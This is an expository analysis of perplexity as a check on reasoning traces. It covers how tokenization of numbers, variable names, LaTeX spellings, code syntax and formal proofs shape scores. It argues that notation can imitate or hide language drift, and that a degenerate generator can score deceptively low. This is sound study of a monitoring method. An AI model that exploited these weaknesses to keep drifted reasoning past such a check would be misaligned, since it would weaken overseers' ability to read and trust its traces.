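Six random digits carry 6 × 3.32 = 19.9 bits if each digit is a token. If the tokenizer groups digits in threes, they make two tokens of log₂ 1000 = 9.97 bits each. The total is still 19.9 bits because the surprisals of the parts add up to the surprisal of the whole, a rule that *Language models emulate certain cognitive profiles* (2024) uses for parts of words. But perplexity depends on the average per token, so it is 10 with one-digit tokens and 1,000 with three-digit tokens. *Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing* (2020) makes the general point that a larger vocabulary artificially raises perplexity.

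The trace about 684 has four numbers with 13 digits in all. *IGC* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left, which would split 25308 into 253 and 08. If the copies have no surprisal, the numbers score as follows:

| | One digit per token | Up to three digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Number tokens | 13 | 5 |
| Perplexity if the model can multiply | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| Perplexity if the result looks random | 4.1 | 39.8 |

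Grouping digits into tokens also changes the score of a whole trace. Adding 60 random digits to 100 tokens of prose with a perplexity of 8 raises the perplexity to 8.7 if each digit is a token and to 17.9 if each token holds three digits. If the 60 digits are perfectly predictable copies, the perplexity falls to 3.7 and 5.7, respectively. Single-digit tokens give the lower score in both cases because they spread the surprisal of new numbers over more tokens and give copied numbers more weight in the average.

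These figures assume that both models give the same probability to the same string of digits, which real models rarely do. In a more realistic comparison, Kreitner and colleagues trained small models of the same design on ordinary web text, with equal token budgets but different ways of encoding numbers. Perplexity was 30.4 with single-digit tokens and 32.6 with a subword tokenizer, which can put several digits into one token. The gap would probably be larger on text with more numbers.

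Single-digit tokens also improved the models' arithmetic. In a separate experiment, where the small models learned arithmetic alongside web text, they got 78 percent of products exactly right with single-digit tokens and 29 percent with subword tokens. A reference model with single-digit tokens may therefore be able to predict more results, as well as having more tokens to average over.

Current models use both systems. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists the early Llama models and Qwen as splitting every digit, and newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models as having a token for every number of up to three digits. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) puts Phi-4 in the second group. Kreitner and colleagues class Qwen3 with the models that group digits, but this is probably a mistake, because the token counts in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model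 Hidden States* (2026) show Qwen using one token for 9, two for 10 and three for 100.

Users may have to infer how a closed model groups digits into tokens. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) used Anthropic's token-counting service to deduce that Claude probably groups digits in threes.

GPT-2 tokenizes numbers less regularly. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), it has single tokens for 819 of the thousand numbers from 0 to 999 and splits the rest into smaller pieces. Two equally unpredictable three-digit numbers can therefore affect its per-token average differently.

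### Early measurements of numerals

In *Numeracy for Language Models*, Spithourakis and Riedel (2018) made the fullest early measurement of how well language models predict numerals. They trained small neural networks on two collections, clinical records from the London Chest Hospital and paragraphs from arXiv papers that mentioned both a table and a number. Numerals made up 4.3 percent of the clinical tokens and 4.0 percent of the scientific ones, counting each numeral as one token regardless of its length.

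The simplest models had a fixed vocabulary of the most frequent words and numerals and replaced everything else with a special symbol. This affected numerals much more than words. *Numerically Grounded Language Models for Semantic Error Correction* (Spithourakis, Augenstein and Riedel, 2016), an earlier paper on the same hospital's records, found that 41.8 percent of numerals were outside the vocabulary, compared with 3.5 percent of words.

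Ordinary perplexity is misleading here, because a model gets credit for predicting "some unknown numeral" without identifying which one. Adjusted perplexity removes this advantage by dividing the probability of the unknown symbol evenly among all the items it replaces:

$$p'(s) = \frac{p(s)}{|\mathrm{OOV}_c|}$$

Here *s* is an unknown word or numeral, and $|\mathrm{OOV}_c|$ is the number of different unknown items in its class *c* (words or numerals). If the model gives the unknown-numeral symbol a probability of 1/4 and that symbol replaces 4,096 different numerals, the surprisal of each numeral rises from 2 bits to 14.

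On the scientific test data, three of the models scored as follows:

| Model | Numerals, unadjusted | Numerals, adjusted | Words, adjusted | All tokens, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 127 | 3,505,856 | 51.8 | 80.6 |
| Separate branch for numerals | 123 | 551 | 49.8 | 54.8 |
| Digit by digit | 520 | 520 | 48.9 | 53.7 |

The plain softmax model chooses among all words and numerals at once. In its row, numerals are only 4 percent of the tokens but raise the adjusted perplexity from about 52 for words alone to about 81 overall. This matches the weighted geometric mean of the word and numeral perplexities, 51.8^0.96 × 3,505,856^0.04, which is about 80.9.

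The second model first predicts whether a word or a numeral comes next, then chooses within that class:

$$p(s) = p(c)\,p(s \mid c)$$

A model with a separate branch for numerals scores them only against each other. Spithourakis and Riedel found that without this branch, the internal representations of all numerals were very similar, apparently because the model had to distinguish them from words. With the branch, each numeral's representation mostly resembled those of numerals of similar size. They conclude that modelling numerals separately can greatly improve perplexity, and their adjusted perplexity for numerals falls from 3.5 million to about 550.

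Almost all of that fall comes from the adjustment, which multiplies the numeral perplexity by about 27,600 for the plain model and by 4.5 for the branched one. Better prediction explains little of it, because the unadjusted perplexity only fell from 127 to 123. By definition, the adjustment depends on which test tokens are unknown, not on how well the model predicts them, so two models with the same vocabulary should get the same adjustment.

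The published figures suggest that the penalty was counted twice for the plain model. The adjustment multiplies its overall perplexity by 2.25, which is the square of the branched model's factor of 1.50. The clinical factors, 2.08 and 1.44, have the same relation. The separate scores for words and numerals are consistent with an error in which each class received the penalty for both. The 2016 paper also used an ordinary softmax on the clinical records, and there the adjustment multiplied numeral perplexity by about 32. In the 2018 clinical results, it multiplied numeral perplexity by about 4,850 for the plain model and 42 for the branched one.

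If the plain model gets the same adjustment as the branched one, its perplexity on scientific text becomes about 570 for numerals, 49 for words and 54 overall. Numerals then raise overall perplexity by about 10 percent instead of more than half. A separate branch would still have helped, but only slightly.

The digit-by-digit model avoids the problem because it can build any numeral. It therefore needs no unknown symbol, and its two numeral scores are equal. Numerals are still much harder to predict than words under this model, with scores of 520 for numerals and 49 for words on the scientific data, and 263 and 5 on the clinical data.

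Spithourakis and Riedel also tried a model that predicts a position on the number line and rounds it to a numeral. It did better than the digit-by-digit model on clinical numerals (226) but worse on scientific ones (683). Many clinical numerals are measurements that fall within a plausible range, such as a stroke volume of 46.1 ml. The scientific papers contain many labels that don't measure anything, such as the catalogue number in "NGC 6334". A new number in a trace may likewise be partly predictable if it measures something familiar.

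Modern reference models have open vocabularies too. *Say Anything but This* (2026) notes that developers introduced subword tokenizers to deal with rare and unknown words. These tokenizers can build any number from pieces, which makes adjusted perplexity unnecessary. They also changed the unit of measurement from the whole numeral to the token. A perplexity of 520 for a whole numeral is 9.0 bits. If the numeral is split into three single-digit tokens, that is an average of 3.0 bits per token, or a perplexity of 8. A number that looked far less predictable than a word in 2018 can therefore look ordinary under a single-digit tokenizer today.

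### Numbers in worked solutions and traces

No one seems to have published the surprisal of copied, computed and new numbers in reasoning traces under a separate reference model. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) comes closest. It reports the average entropy of several models' predictions on the solutions supplied with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The average was 4.2 bits per token for GPT-2, 2.7 for Pythia-1.4B and 0.7 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

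These averages cover words as well as numbers, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from arithmetic. Qwen's single-digit tokens and its training data could both contribute. A version of the same Qwen model with extra mathematical training had higher entropy (1.0 bit), so more mathematical training doesn't guarantee more confident predictions.

Evidence from the models that write the traces is also inconsistent across models. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists simple calculations among the low-entropy parts of a reasoning path, and *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* attributes the value of low-entropy tokens in mathematics to numbers. On the AIME competition problems, however, keeping low-entropy tokens consistently beat random selection only for the four Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models. For the two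 gpt-oss models, the advantage was negligible or reversed.

Digit grouping might explain the difference, since gpt-oss has tokens of up to three digits and Qwen splits every digit. It also affects the study's entropy measurements, which used only the 20 most probable tokens at each position. Those 20 can include all ten single digits but only a small fraction of the thousand three-digit strings. The recorded entropy could not exceed log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, even when the true entropy of a new three-digit number was nearly 10 bits. The finding that numbers have low entropy is therefore more reliable for models that write one digit at a time.

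## Variable names, LaTeX commands, code and formal proofs

In code, and probably in algebra and formal proofs, most of the surprisal comes from names. The first use of a name, like the first use of a number, is hard to predict because the writer could have chosen many others, but the reference model can copy it afterwards. Brackets and keywords have little surprisal at any point. Writers can also change a name or spelling without changing the meaning, so two traces with the same reasoning can have different perplexities.

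### Renaming the variables in a derivation

Take a five-line proof that the square of an even number is even:

1. Let *n* be even.
2. Then *n* = 2*k* for some integer *k*.
3. So *n*² = 4*k*².
4. Thus *n*² = 2(2*k*²).
5. Hence *n*² is even.

If every word, letter, digit and symbol is one token, the proof has 40 tokens, nine of which are *n* or *k*. Suppose the reference model gives *n* a probability of 1/8 after "Let" and *k* a probability of 1/2 after "*n* = 2", so their first uses have 3 bits and 1 bit of surprisal. Suppose also that the seven later uses have half a bit each, because the model can copy the letters, and the other 31 tokens average 1.5 bits. The total is 54 bits, which gives a perplexity of 2.5.

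Replacing *n* with *q* and *k* with *h* leaves the proof just as valid, but these letters are less common for integers. If their first uses have probabilities of 1/256 and 1/64, they carry 8 and 6 bits, and the perplexity rises to 3.0. A third version keeps *k* and calls the even number "evenNumber", as a programmer might. Suppose the tokenizer splits this name into three pieces that total 9 bits at first use, and the extra pieces add no surprisal in later uses.

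| Names | Tokens | Bits at first uses | Bits elsewhere | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n*, *k* | 40 | 4 | 50 | 2.5 |
| *q*, *h* | 40 | 14 | 50 | 3.0 |
| evenNumber, *k* | 50 | 10 | 50 | 2.3 |

The long name raises the total surprisal by 6 bits compared with *n*, but it lowers the perplexity because most of the tokens it adds are predictable copies.

These figures assume that renaming affects only the first uses. With a real model it would probably affect other tokens too, since "even" is a less obvious continuation of "Let *q* be" than of "Let *n* be". The effect of a single renaming shrinks as the trace gets longer. Ten extra bits raise the perplexity of this 40-token proof by 19 percent, but would raise the perplexity of a 400-token trace by less than 2 percent. The effect doesn't shrink in this way if the trace keeps introducing new symbols. Reusing *x* for a second quantity would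 avoid some of this surprisal, but would make the trace harder to follow.

### Equivalent spellings in LaTeX

LaTeX allows many spellings of the same formula. Müller and Kaliszyk (2021), in *Disambiguating Symbolic Expressions in Informal Documents*, trained a model to translate ordinary LaTeX into a version in which each symbol's meaning is explicit. One of their examples is a dictionary entry for multiplication, where the product of *a* and *b* appears as *a*·*b*, *ab* and *a*×*b*. In the translation, all three use the same command, and an option sets the notation.

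The surprisal of a formula therefore has two parts:

$$-\log_2 p(\text{spelling}) = -\log_2 p(\text{content}) - \log_2 p(\text{spelling} \mid \text{content})$$

Here *p*(content) is the combined probability of all the spellings with the same meaning. Suppose a reference model is certain that the product of *a* and *b* comes next, and gives *ab* a probability of 1/2 and each of the other two spellings 1/4. The content then has no surprisal, but *ab* still has 1 bit and the others have 2 bits each. Being better at mathematics wouldn't help the model reduce this surprisal. It could only learn which spelling writers tend to prefer, or pick up this writer's preference from earlier in the trace. If the writer alternates between spellings, the surprisal stays high.

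Some LaTeX variants look the same in print, such as `\frac12` and `\frac{1}{2}`, or `\le` and `\leq`. Müller and Kaliszyk treat extra spaces, spacing commands and unnecessary parentheses as non-semantic. Before training, they removed such commands from their text and put braces around every argument to reduce the differences between authors.

Lee and Casalnuovo (2018) found in *Is "Naturalness" a result of deliberate choice?* that swapping operators around or adding or removing parentheses generally made Java expressions less predictable, as in the 2019 rewriting experiment by Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues. The same is likely true of LaTeX.

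Much of the remaining text in a LaTeX formula is almost completely predictable from what precedes it. In `\frac{a}{b}`, the brace after `\frac` is close to certain, as is the one that opens the denominator. The closing braces have slightly more surprisal, because the writer could have continued with something like *a* + 1. `\end{aligned}` only repeats the name given in `\begin{aligned}`. A long formula full of such commands can have a low perplexity even if its raw form is hard to read.

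Identical tokens can also have different meanings. Müller and Kaliszyk point out that "*a*+*b*" can mean adding numbers, an operation on vectors or joining two strings. If a trace uses the wrong meaning, the formula stays the same, so its surprisal may not reveal the mistake.

### Syntax and names in code

*Natural Software Revisited* (Rahman, Palani and Rigby, 2019) investigates how much of code's predictability comes from its syntax. Rahman's master's thesis, *Analyzing the Predictability of Source Code* (2018), contains an earlier version of the study with detailed figures. That version covers 134 open-source projects in seven programming languages, with 23 to 26 million tokens per language.

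Rahman and his co-authors counted separators (such as brackets and semicolons), keywords and operators as syntax. They trained n-gram models on the code, then deleted the syntax and trained new models on what remained, which was mostly names and literal values such as numbers and quoted text. With trigram models, the results were:

| Language | Syntax, share of tokens | Rise in bits per token without syntax | Names and literals, estimated share of surprisal |
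|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 59% | 90% | 78% |
| C# | 61% | 78% | 69% |
| C | 60% | 81% | 73% |
| JavaScript | 61% | 35% | 53% |
| Python | 53% | 82% | 85% |
| Ruby | 41% | 43% | 85% |
| Scala | 54% | 13% | 52% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. In Java, names and literals are 40.8 percent of the tokens, and their average surprisal without syntax is 1.90 times the average for complete code. They therefore account for about 0.408 × 1.90, or 78 percent, of the total surprisal. By this estimate, the average Java name or literal has about five times the surprisal of the average syntax token.

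The estimate assumes that names have the same surprisal with and without the syntax around them, which is only roughly true. Deleting the syntax removes clues, such as the dot before a method name, but it also brings earlier names within a trigram model's range. In all seven languages, names and literals make up a larger share of the surprisal than of the tokens, though only slightly larger in Scala. A language's share of syntax tokens predicts this effect poorly, since JavaScript has as much syntax as C# but less than half the rise.

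Rahman and his co-authors conclude that syntax makes code look much more predictable. With trigram models, English books from Project Gutenberg needed 2.7 times as many bits per token as complete Java, but only 1.4 times as many as Java without syntax. English answers from the programming forum StackOverflow, with the code removed, needed only about 1.2 times as many bits as Java without syntax. The published abstract describes code without syntax as predictable "only at levels slightly above English". *Is Code Really More 'Natural' Than English?*, a later summary of the paper, puts the difference from technical English at 10 to 20 percent.

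This difference is probably larger than it looks, because they processed the English in a way that made it easier to predict. They removed common function words and reduced the remaining StackOverflow words to their stems, so "discard" and "discarded" became the same token. They did nothing similar to the names in Java.

Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018) also found that Java remains more repetitive than English after allowing for grammar and syntax, so both studies suggest that syntax doesn't explain the whole difference.

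Familiar names are easier to predict than names from a single project. Rahman reduced the Java code to names from Java's standard library, such as "String" and "InputStreamReader". A version that also kept project-specific names, such as "BankAccount" in a banking program, needed about 30 percent more bits per token with most of the models. In a reasoning trace, a call to a standard function should therefore have lower surprisal than a call to a newly invented helper function, at least the first time each appears.

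Replacing names is a cleaner test than deleting tokens because it keeps the code's structure. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, compared 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C with versions that AI models wrote from the same descriptions. They trained separate n-gram models on code from each source (the human programmers and each AI model) and tested them on other code from the same source. They repeated the test with each name or literal replaced by a placeholder for its role, such as function, parameter or variable.

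Replacing names and literals with placeholders generally lowered surprisal per token. This is expected because a placeholder contains less information than the name it stands for, so only the size of the fall is informative. Improta and colleagues take a large fall to mean that the code's predictability depends heavily on naming. More directly, the fall measures how much surprisal the choice of names and literals added.

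They also suggest that AI models reuse their vocabulary more than people do, which would make names in model-written code easier to predict. As evidence, they report that the AI code had 85 to 88 percent as many distinct tokens as the human code. These figures don't support the claim, because the AI functions were only about half as long, so the models used each distinct token fewer times on average than the human programmers did.

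### Formal proofs

A formal proof is written for a proof assistant, a program that checks every step. *On the Naturalness of Proofs* (Hellendoorn, Devanbu and Alipour, 2018) measured how predictable proofs are for two such programs, Coq and HOL Light. The Coq proofs came from 17 GitHub projects and contained 9.8 million tokens. The HOL Light data had 108 million tokens and recorded the steps the program carried out, rather than proofs as people wrote them.

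The researchers trained three language models on about 90 percent of each collection and tested them on the rest. The cache model is an n-gram model that also stores sequences from the file it is processing.

| Model | Coq, bits per token | Coq, perplexity | HOL Light, bits per token | HOL Light, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram | 3.52 | 11.5 | 2.49 | 5.6 |
| Neural network | 3.03 | 8.2 | 1.72 | 3.3 |
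| N-gram with cache | 2.28 | 4.9 | 1.28 | 2.4 |

Hellendoorn and colleagues compare the plain n-gram scores with scores of 6 to 8 bits for natural language, and note that Coq's score is close to typical scores for Java. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from the gap between Coq and HOL Light. HOL Light had more training data and a vocabulary of only 1,837 tokens, compared with 37,813 for Coq. Its vocabulary was smaller mainly because the recorded steps had lost the original variable names. A more verbose language also tends to score lower per token.

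The cache more than halved the perplexity in both collections. The researchers think this is partly because it captures repeated references to the same lemmas (previously proved results). It also captures repeated patterns of argument. A cache that stored only single tokens gave 2.41 bits, apparently for HOL Light, barely better than the plain model's 2.49. Storing whole sequences lowered the score to 1.28. A modern reference model can likewise use everything in its context, so a proof that repeats the same kind of step should become easier to predict as it goes on.

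The neural network's scores may be slightly too low, because it replaced tokens that occurred only once in its training data with a generic "unknown" symbol. Khanfir, Jimenez and colleagues (2022) note in *CodeBERT-NT* that many n-gram models do the same with rare tokens, and that in code this often affects variable names. When Hellendoorn and colleagues gave the network no credit for predicting the symbol, its top-guess accuracy on Coq fell only from 56.6 to 56.2 percent. They didn't report a corrected entropy, which a few rare names with very high surprisal could raise without much effect on accuracy.

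All three models had also trained on files from the same collection, and in Coq's case from the same 17 projects, so their training data probably included many of the lemma names. A general-purpose reference model trained on little Coq would probably predict the proofs less accurately.

No comparable measurement seems to exist for Lean, a newer proof assistant, but its main library, Mathlib, gives some idea of how hard its proofs are to predict. According to *Generating Millions Of Lean Theorems With Proofs By Exploring State Transition Graphs* (2025), Mathlib has more than 200 built-in tactics (commands that carry out a proof step), and most of its theorems can also serve as tactics, for a total in the hundreds of thousands. An even choice among 200 options has 7.6 bits of surprisal, and one among 200,000 has 17.6. A good model's surprisal should be far lower, because the statement to be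 proved rules out most of the options.

A Lean proof usually doesn't show what remains to be proved after each step. The reference model has to infer this, much as it has to compute the result of a sum. Models that can follow the proof should assign the next step a much higher probability than models that have only learned Lean's surface patterns.

Local names are also arbitrary. The same paper on generating theorems gives the example of `rw [mul_comm a b]` and `rw [mul_comm x y]`, which apply the same rule (that the order of multiplication doesn't matter) to variables with different names. Earlier systems treated these as different tactics, so the researchers replaced variable and hypothesis names with standard ones before comparing steps. A perplexity score on the original text includes the surprisal of the names.

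Some indirect evidence suggests that exact library names are difficult for current models. *AIProver* (2026) describes a system for translating mathematical research into Lean, whose prompt lists three mistakes that account for most failures. The first is inventing lemma names, and the prompt tells the model to search Mathlib whenever it isn't certain that a name exists. The prompt gives no counts, and its warning concerns writing Lean, which is harder than scoring it. A model that gives a wrong name a probability of 1/2 and the right one 1/4 will tend to write the wrong name, but the right one still has only 2 bits of surprisal. An invented name that follows Mathlib's naming conventions could have lower surprisal than a real name that doesn't.

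A reference model's tokenizer may matter as well as its training. *Learning an Effective Premise Retrieval Model for Efficient Mathematical Formalization* (2025) tested how well models find useful theorems for a given Lean proof. General models did worse than specialized ones, even after fine-tuning. The best results came from a model with a tokenizer retrained on Lean, and a system that reads text byte by byte also did relatively well. The paper suggests that reading bytes may help with Lean's special symbols. Fine-tuning a general model may therefore not be enough to make it a good reference for Lean, although finding theorems is a different task from predicting tokens. The hardest test used theorems that hadn't appeared in training, so specialized training may also help less with proofs that rely on new lemmas.

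### What a better reference model can remove

A better reference model can reduce divergence, such as the surprisal of unfamiliar notation or of a calculation that a weaker model can't predict, but it can't reduce the entropy from the writer's free choices. The last column of this table is largely inferred, because there seem to be no published measurements of surprisal by symbol type in reasoning traces.

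| Symbol type | Why it is surprising | When the surprisal falls | Would a better reference remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New variable name | Many other names would do | After the first use | Only partly, by learning conventions such as *n* for an integer |
| One of several equivalent spellings | The others mean the same | Once the trace keeps to one spelling | Only partly, by learning which is most common |
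| Bracket, closing brace or keyword | It may be unclear where an expression ends | Low from the start | Mostly, with enough training on the notation |
| Standard function or library lemma | The exact name is one of very many | After the first use | Mostly, though the choice of lemma may stay uncertain |
| Name of a newly defined function or lemma | The writer invented it | After the definition | Only partly, by learning naming conventions |
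| Step in a formal proof | It depends on a goal that the text may not show | When similar steps recur | Partly, if the model can follow the proof |
| Rare symbol, such as ∀ in Lean | The model has seldom seen it, and the tokenizer may split it | After a few uses | Mostly |
| New number | Nothing earlier determines it | When the trace repeats it | Hardly at all |
| Calculated number | The model may be unable to do the sum | When the trace repeats it | Yes, if the model can do the sum |

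## How formal notation gets mistaken for drift

A high perplexity score shows only that the reference model assigned the trace low probability. To conclude that the trace's language has drifted, the user must also assume that the low probability doesn't come from free choices, such as new numbers and variable names, and that the reference model represents human writers fairly. Formal notation often makes one or both assumptions false. Predictable notation can also hide real drift.

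### What counts as drift

Sullivan and Koller define language drift as the gap between two probability distributions. One, written $P^{HL}$, gives the probability that people would write a particular trace and answer in response to a prompt *x*. The other, π, gives the model's probabilities. The drift of the model is

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^{HL}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

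where the average runs over the prompts that people write. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions *P* and *Q* over the same items,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\log_2 \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

This divergence is the average extra surprisal that text from *P* has under *Q* compared with *P*. As *Natural Language Statistical Features of LSTM-generated Texts* (2018) explains, the divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive when they don't, and swapping *P* and *Q* changes its value.

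Suppose people continue a proof with "so" half the time and with "thus" almost all the rest of the time, and write "vantage" there about once in a million times (2⁻²⁰). "Vantage" is one of the odd words that *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* mentions from the traces of OpenAI's o3 model. Two invented models compare with people as follows:

| Model | "so" | "thus" | "vantage" | Divergence from people to model | Divergence from model to people |
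|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefers "so" | 63/64 | 1/64 | almost 0 | 2.0 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Inserts "vantage" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.5 bits | 4.3 bits |

Sullivan and Koller define drift as the divergence from people to model, which mainly penalises a model for not writing what people would write. By that measure, the model that rarely writes "thus" has drifted further than the one that writes "vantage" a quarter of the time. Someone checking traces for gibberish usually wants to know whether a model writes things people wouldn't, which is mainly what the divergence from model to people penalises.

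The definition covers answers as well as traces. A model that always answers correctly has infinite drift, even if its traces are in ordinary English, because people sometimes give wrong answers and the model gives those answers a probability of zero. Sullivan and Koller use this to prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can earn. They argue that it should count as drift, using the example of a problem that people usually get wrong. If a model wrote the usual mistaken trace and then gave the correct answer, the words of the trace would no longer have their normal meaning.

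But a model could also write, in plain language, a correct solution that people rarely find. That would count as drift under the definition, even though no word is used in a new way. To judge whether a trace is readable, it makes more sense to ask how people would write the same reasoning.

Sullivan and Koller allow the human distribution to depend on the task, so $P^{HL}$ could describe how people write when they do mathematics. People write equations when they solve algebra problems, so a page of algebra in answer to one isn't drift, even if a model trained on news articles gives it a high perplexity. Sullivan and Koller aren't sure, though, whether switching between languages counts as drift, because bilingual people do it too.

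### What the score of a trace measures

No one can calculate $P^{HL}$, and a perplexity check puts a reference model *R* in its place. For a trace *z*, the total surprisal under *R* splits into three parts:

$$-\log_2 R(z) = -\log_2 \pi(z) + \log_2 \frac{\pi(z)}{P^{HL}(z)} + \log_2 \frac{P^{HL}(z)}{R(z)}$$

The added terms cancel, so the two sides are equal for any trace. (The prompt is left out to keep the formula short.) Averaging over the traces that the model writes gives

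$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}\left[-\log_2 R(z)\right] = H(\pi) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, P^{HL}) + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}\left[\log_2 \frac{P^{HL}(z)}{R(z)}\right]$$

The average surprisal is the sum of three parts: the writer's entropy, the divergence of its writing from human writing, and the error of the reference model. The error is positive when the reference gives the writer's traces less probability than an accurate model of human writing would. The divergence from human writing and the reference's error add up to the writer's divergence from the reference, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, R)$, so the average surprisal is entropy plus divergence, as it was for single tokens.

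Very different traces can have the same score. In these invented examples, the figures are bits per token:

| Kind of trace | Writer's entropy | Divergence from human writing | Reference's error | Average surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with many trial values | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Formal proof in Lean | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Prose that has drifted | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 3.0 |

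All three have a perplexity of 8, but only one has drifted. New numbers and names raise the writer's entropy, while symbols unfamiliar to the reference model and calculations it can't do raise its error.

An evaluator who has the generating model's probabilities can subtract that model's entropy from the average surprisal. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) sets out this relation for text-generating models, in which the difference equals the generating model's divergence from the reference model. The subtraction would separate the arithmetic in the table from the drifted prose, but it would not separate the Lean proof from that prose, because the reference model's error would remain in the score.

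The score also reverses the direction of Sullivan and Koller's definition, since it averages over text the model wrote. Estimating drift as they define it would require scoring human solutions under the model being tested. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) measured both directions in a translation game taken from Lee, Cho and Kiela's *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019). One model translates French into English and a second translates that English into German. The training aims at good German, so the English in the middle can change.

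Lu and colleagues scored the model's English under an outside language model, and also scored human translations under the model itself. Seeded iterated learning, a training method, kept the model's English fairly close to human translations, but the model assigned those translations much lower probability than a model trained with a rival method did. A model can therefore write acceptable English while losing much of its ability to predict what people write.

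*Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) points out that when every model scores the same human text with the same tokenizer, the entropy of that text is constant, so any difference between the models' scores comes from divergence. This is an advantage of scoring human text, but the method requires human solutions to the same problems and access to the model's probabilities, and it evaluates a model as a whole rather than a single trace.

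*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* found a similar difference between the two scoring directions. As reinforcement learning continued, the trained model's traces became more predictable to the base model, while the base model's original solutions, right or wrong, became less predictable to the trained model. If the base model stood in for human writers, its scores on the trained model's traces would suggest decreasing drift, while Sullivan and Koller's measure would show increasing drift.

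### The argument from high perplexity to drift

Written out in full, the argument for drift is:

1. The trace has high perplexity under the reference model.
2. The surprise comes from a mismatch between the writer and the reference, not from choices that no reader could predict.
3. The reference predicts this kind of text about as well as an accurate model of human writing would.
4. The trace is therefore unlike what people would write.
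5. It is unlike human writing because of its language, not because of its content.
6. The language has therefore drifted.

Whether a perplexity score is high depends on what the user compares it with. Tokenizers group digits differently, for example, so a threshold set under one reference model means little under another.

High perplexity may also come from the text's entropy rather than from a mismatch with the scoring model. *MAUVE* (2021), which introduced a measure of the gap between human and machine text, compares two sources of text by their perplexity under the same outside model. The difference in perplexity depends only on how far each source diverges from that model if the two have equal entropy; otherwise, it also depends on their entropies. Traces often differ in entropy, for example because some contain more trial values than others.

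In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), seven models scored reasoning about 120 programming-contest problems, with the problem supplied as context. Five of them gave their own reasoning higher average perplexity than other models' reasoning. A model that samples from its own probabilities has no divergence from itself, so the surprisal of its own traces comes entirely from entropy.

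Two models can't each assign lower perplexity to the other's traces than to their own, because each would then need higher entropy than the other. Unless differences in tokenizers or sampling settings explain this result, it can only hold as an average over several other models.

When a trace contains notation, the weakest assumption is often that the reference is a good model of human writing. That assumption can be badly wrong. Gao and colleagues' models, which were trained on different data, gave the same research papers very different scores. People wrote those papers, so none of the difference was drift.

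Sullivan and Koller face the same problem when they use three small chat models as stand-ins for human readers. They concede that all three have drifted by an unknown amount, but argue that three different models are very unlikely to have drifted to the same point, so averaging over them gives a rough estimate. But averaging only reduces errors that differ between models. If none of the three was trained on much Lean, all of them would assign high perplexity to a Lean proof.

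Even a trace that people would be unlikely to write may be unusual only in its content. An original proof step or the name of a rare compound has high surprisal in ordinary language. So does a mistake, such as a wrong digit in a sum that the reference model can do. A mistake matters for other reasons, but it doesn't make a trace hard to read.

The argument is stronger for text without notation. When Lee and colleagues trained their translators on the German alone, the English in the middle became much less like human translations, and its BLEU score, which measures overlap with them from 0 to 100, fell from 27.2 to 12.4. Its surprisal under an outside language model also rose clearly. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of research on how AI systems develop languages, lists this kind of surprisal among the usual measures of drift, but describes it as a measure of structure,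 so it doesn't test meaning.

It is also unsafe to treat a low score as evidence that a trace hasn't drifted, as Franca and Tong show. They built four text generators that need no training, one of which repeats the 400 most common tokens of a web collection in a fixed order. Its output begins with ", the. to of and a in" and makes no sense, yet its perplexity was 19.6. Genuine web text scored 17.1, and a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 20.7. On a second collection, a similar list of 64 tokens scored 29.4, far below the 56.9 of real text. The generator writes the same thing every time, so its entropy is zero, which offsets a very large divergence.

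### How the share of notation changes the score

A change in the mix of prose and notation can imitate drift or hide it. The figures in this table are invented:

| Share of notation | Prose, bits per token | Notation, bits per token | Average bits | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 | 5 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 5 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 1 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 1 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
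| 60% | 4 | 1 | 2.2 | 4.6 |

Suppose the prose in a trace has 2.5 bits of surprisal per token. If notation has 5 bits, raising its share of tokens from 20 to 60 percent doubles the trace's perplexity from 8 to 16, even though the prose hasn't changed. If notation has only 1 bit, the same change lowers the perplexity from 4.6 to 3.0. If the prose then worsens to 4 bits, raising its own perplexity from 5.7 to 16, the trace's perplexity returns to 4.6. This matches the sound trace with 20 percent notation, so comparing the two scores would not reveal the worse prose.

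The effect of the mix can be separated from the effect of the language. Let *f* be the share of notation, *a* the average surprisal of the prose and *b* that of the notation, with subscripts 1 and 2 for the two traces. The difference between their averages $\bar{s}$ is

$$\bar{s}_2 - \bar{s}_1 = (f_2 - f_1)(b_1 - a_1) + (1 - f_2)(a_2 - a_1) + f_2\,(b_2 - b_1)$$

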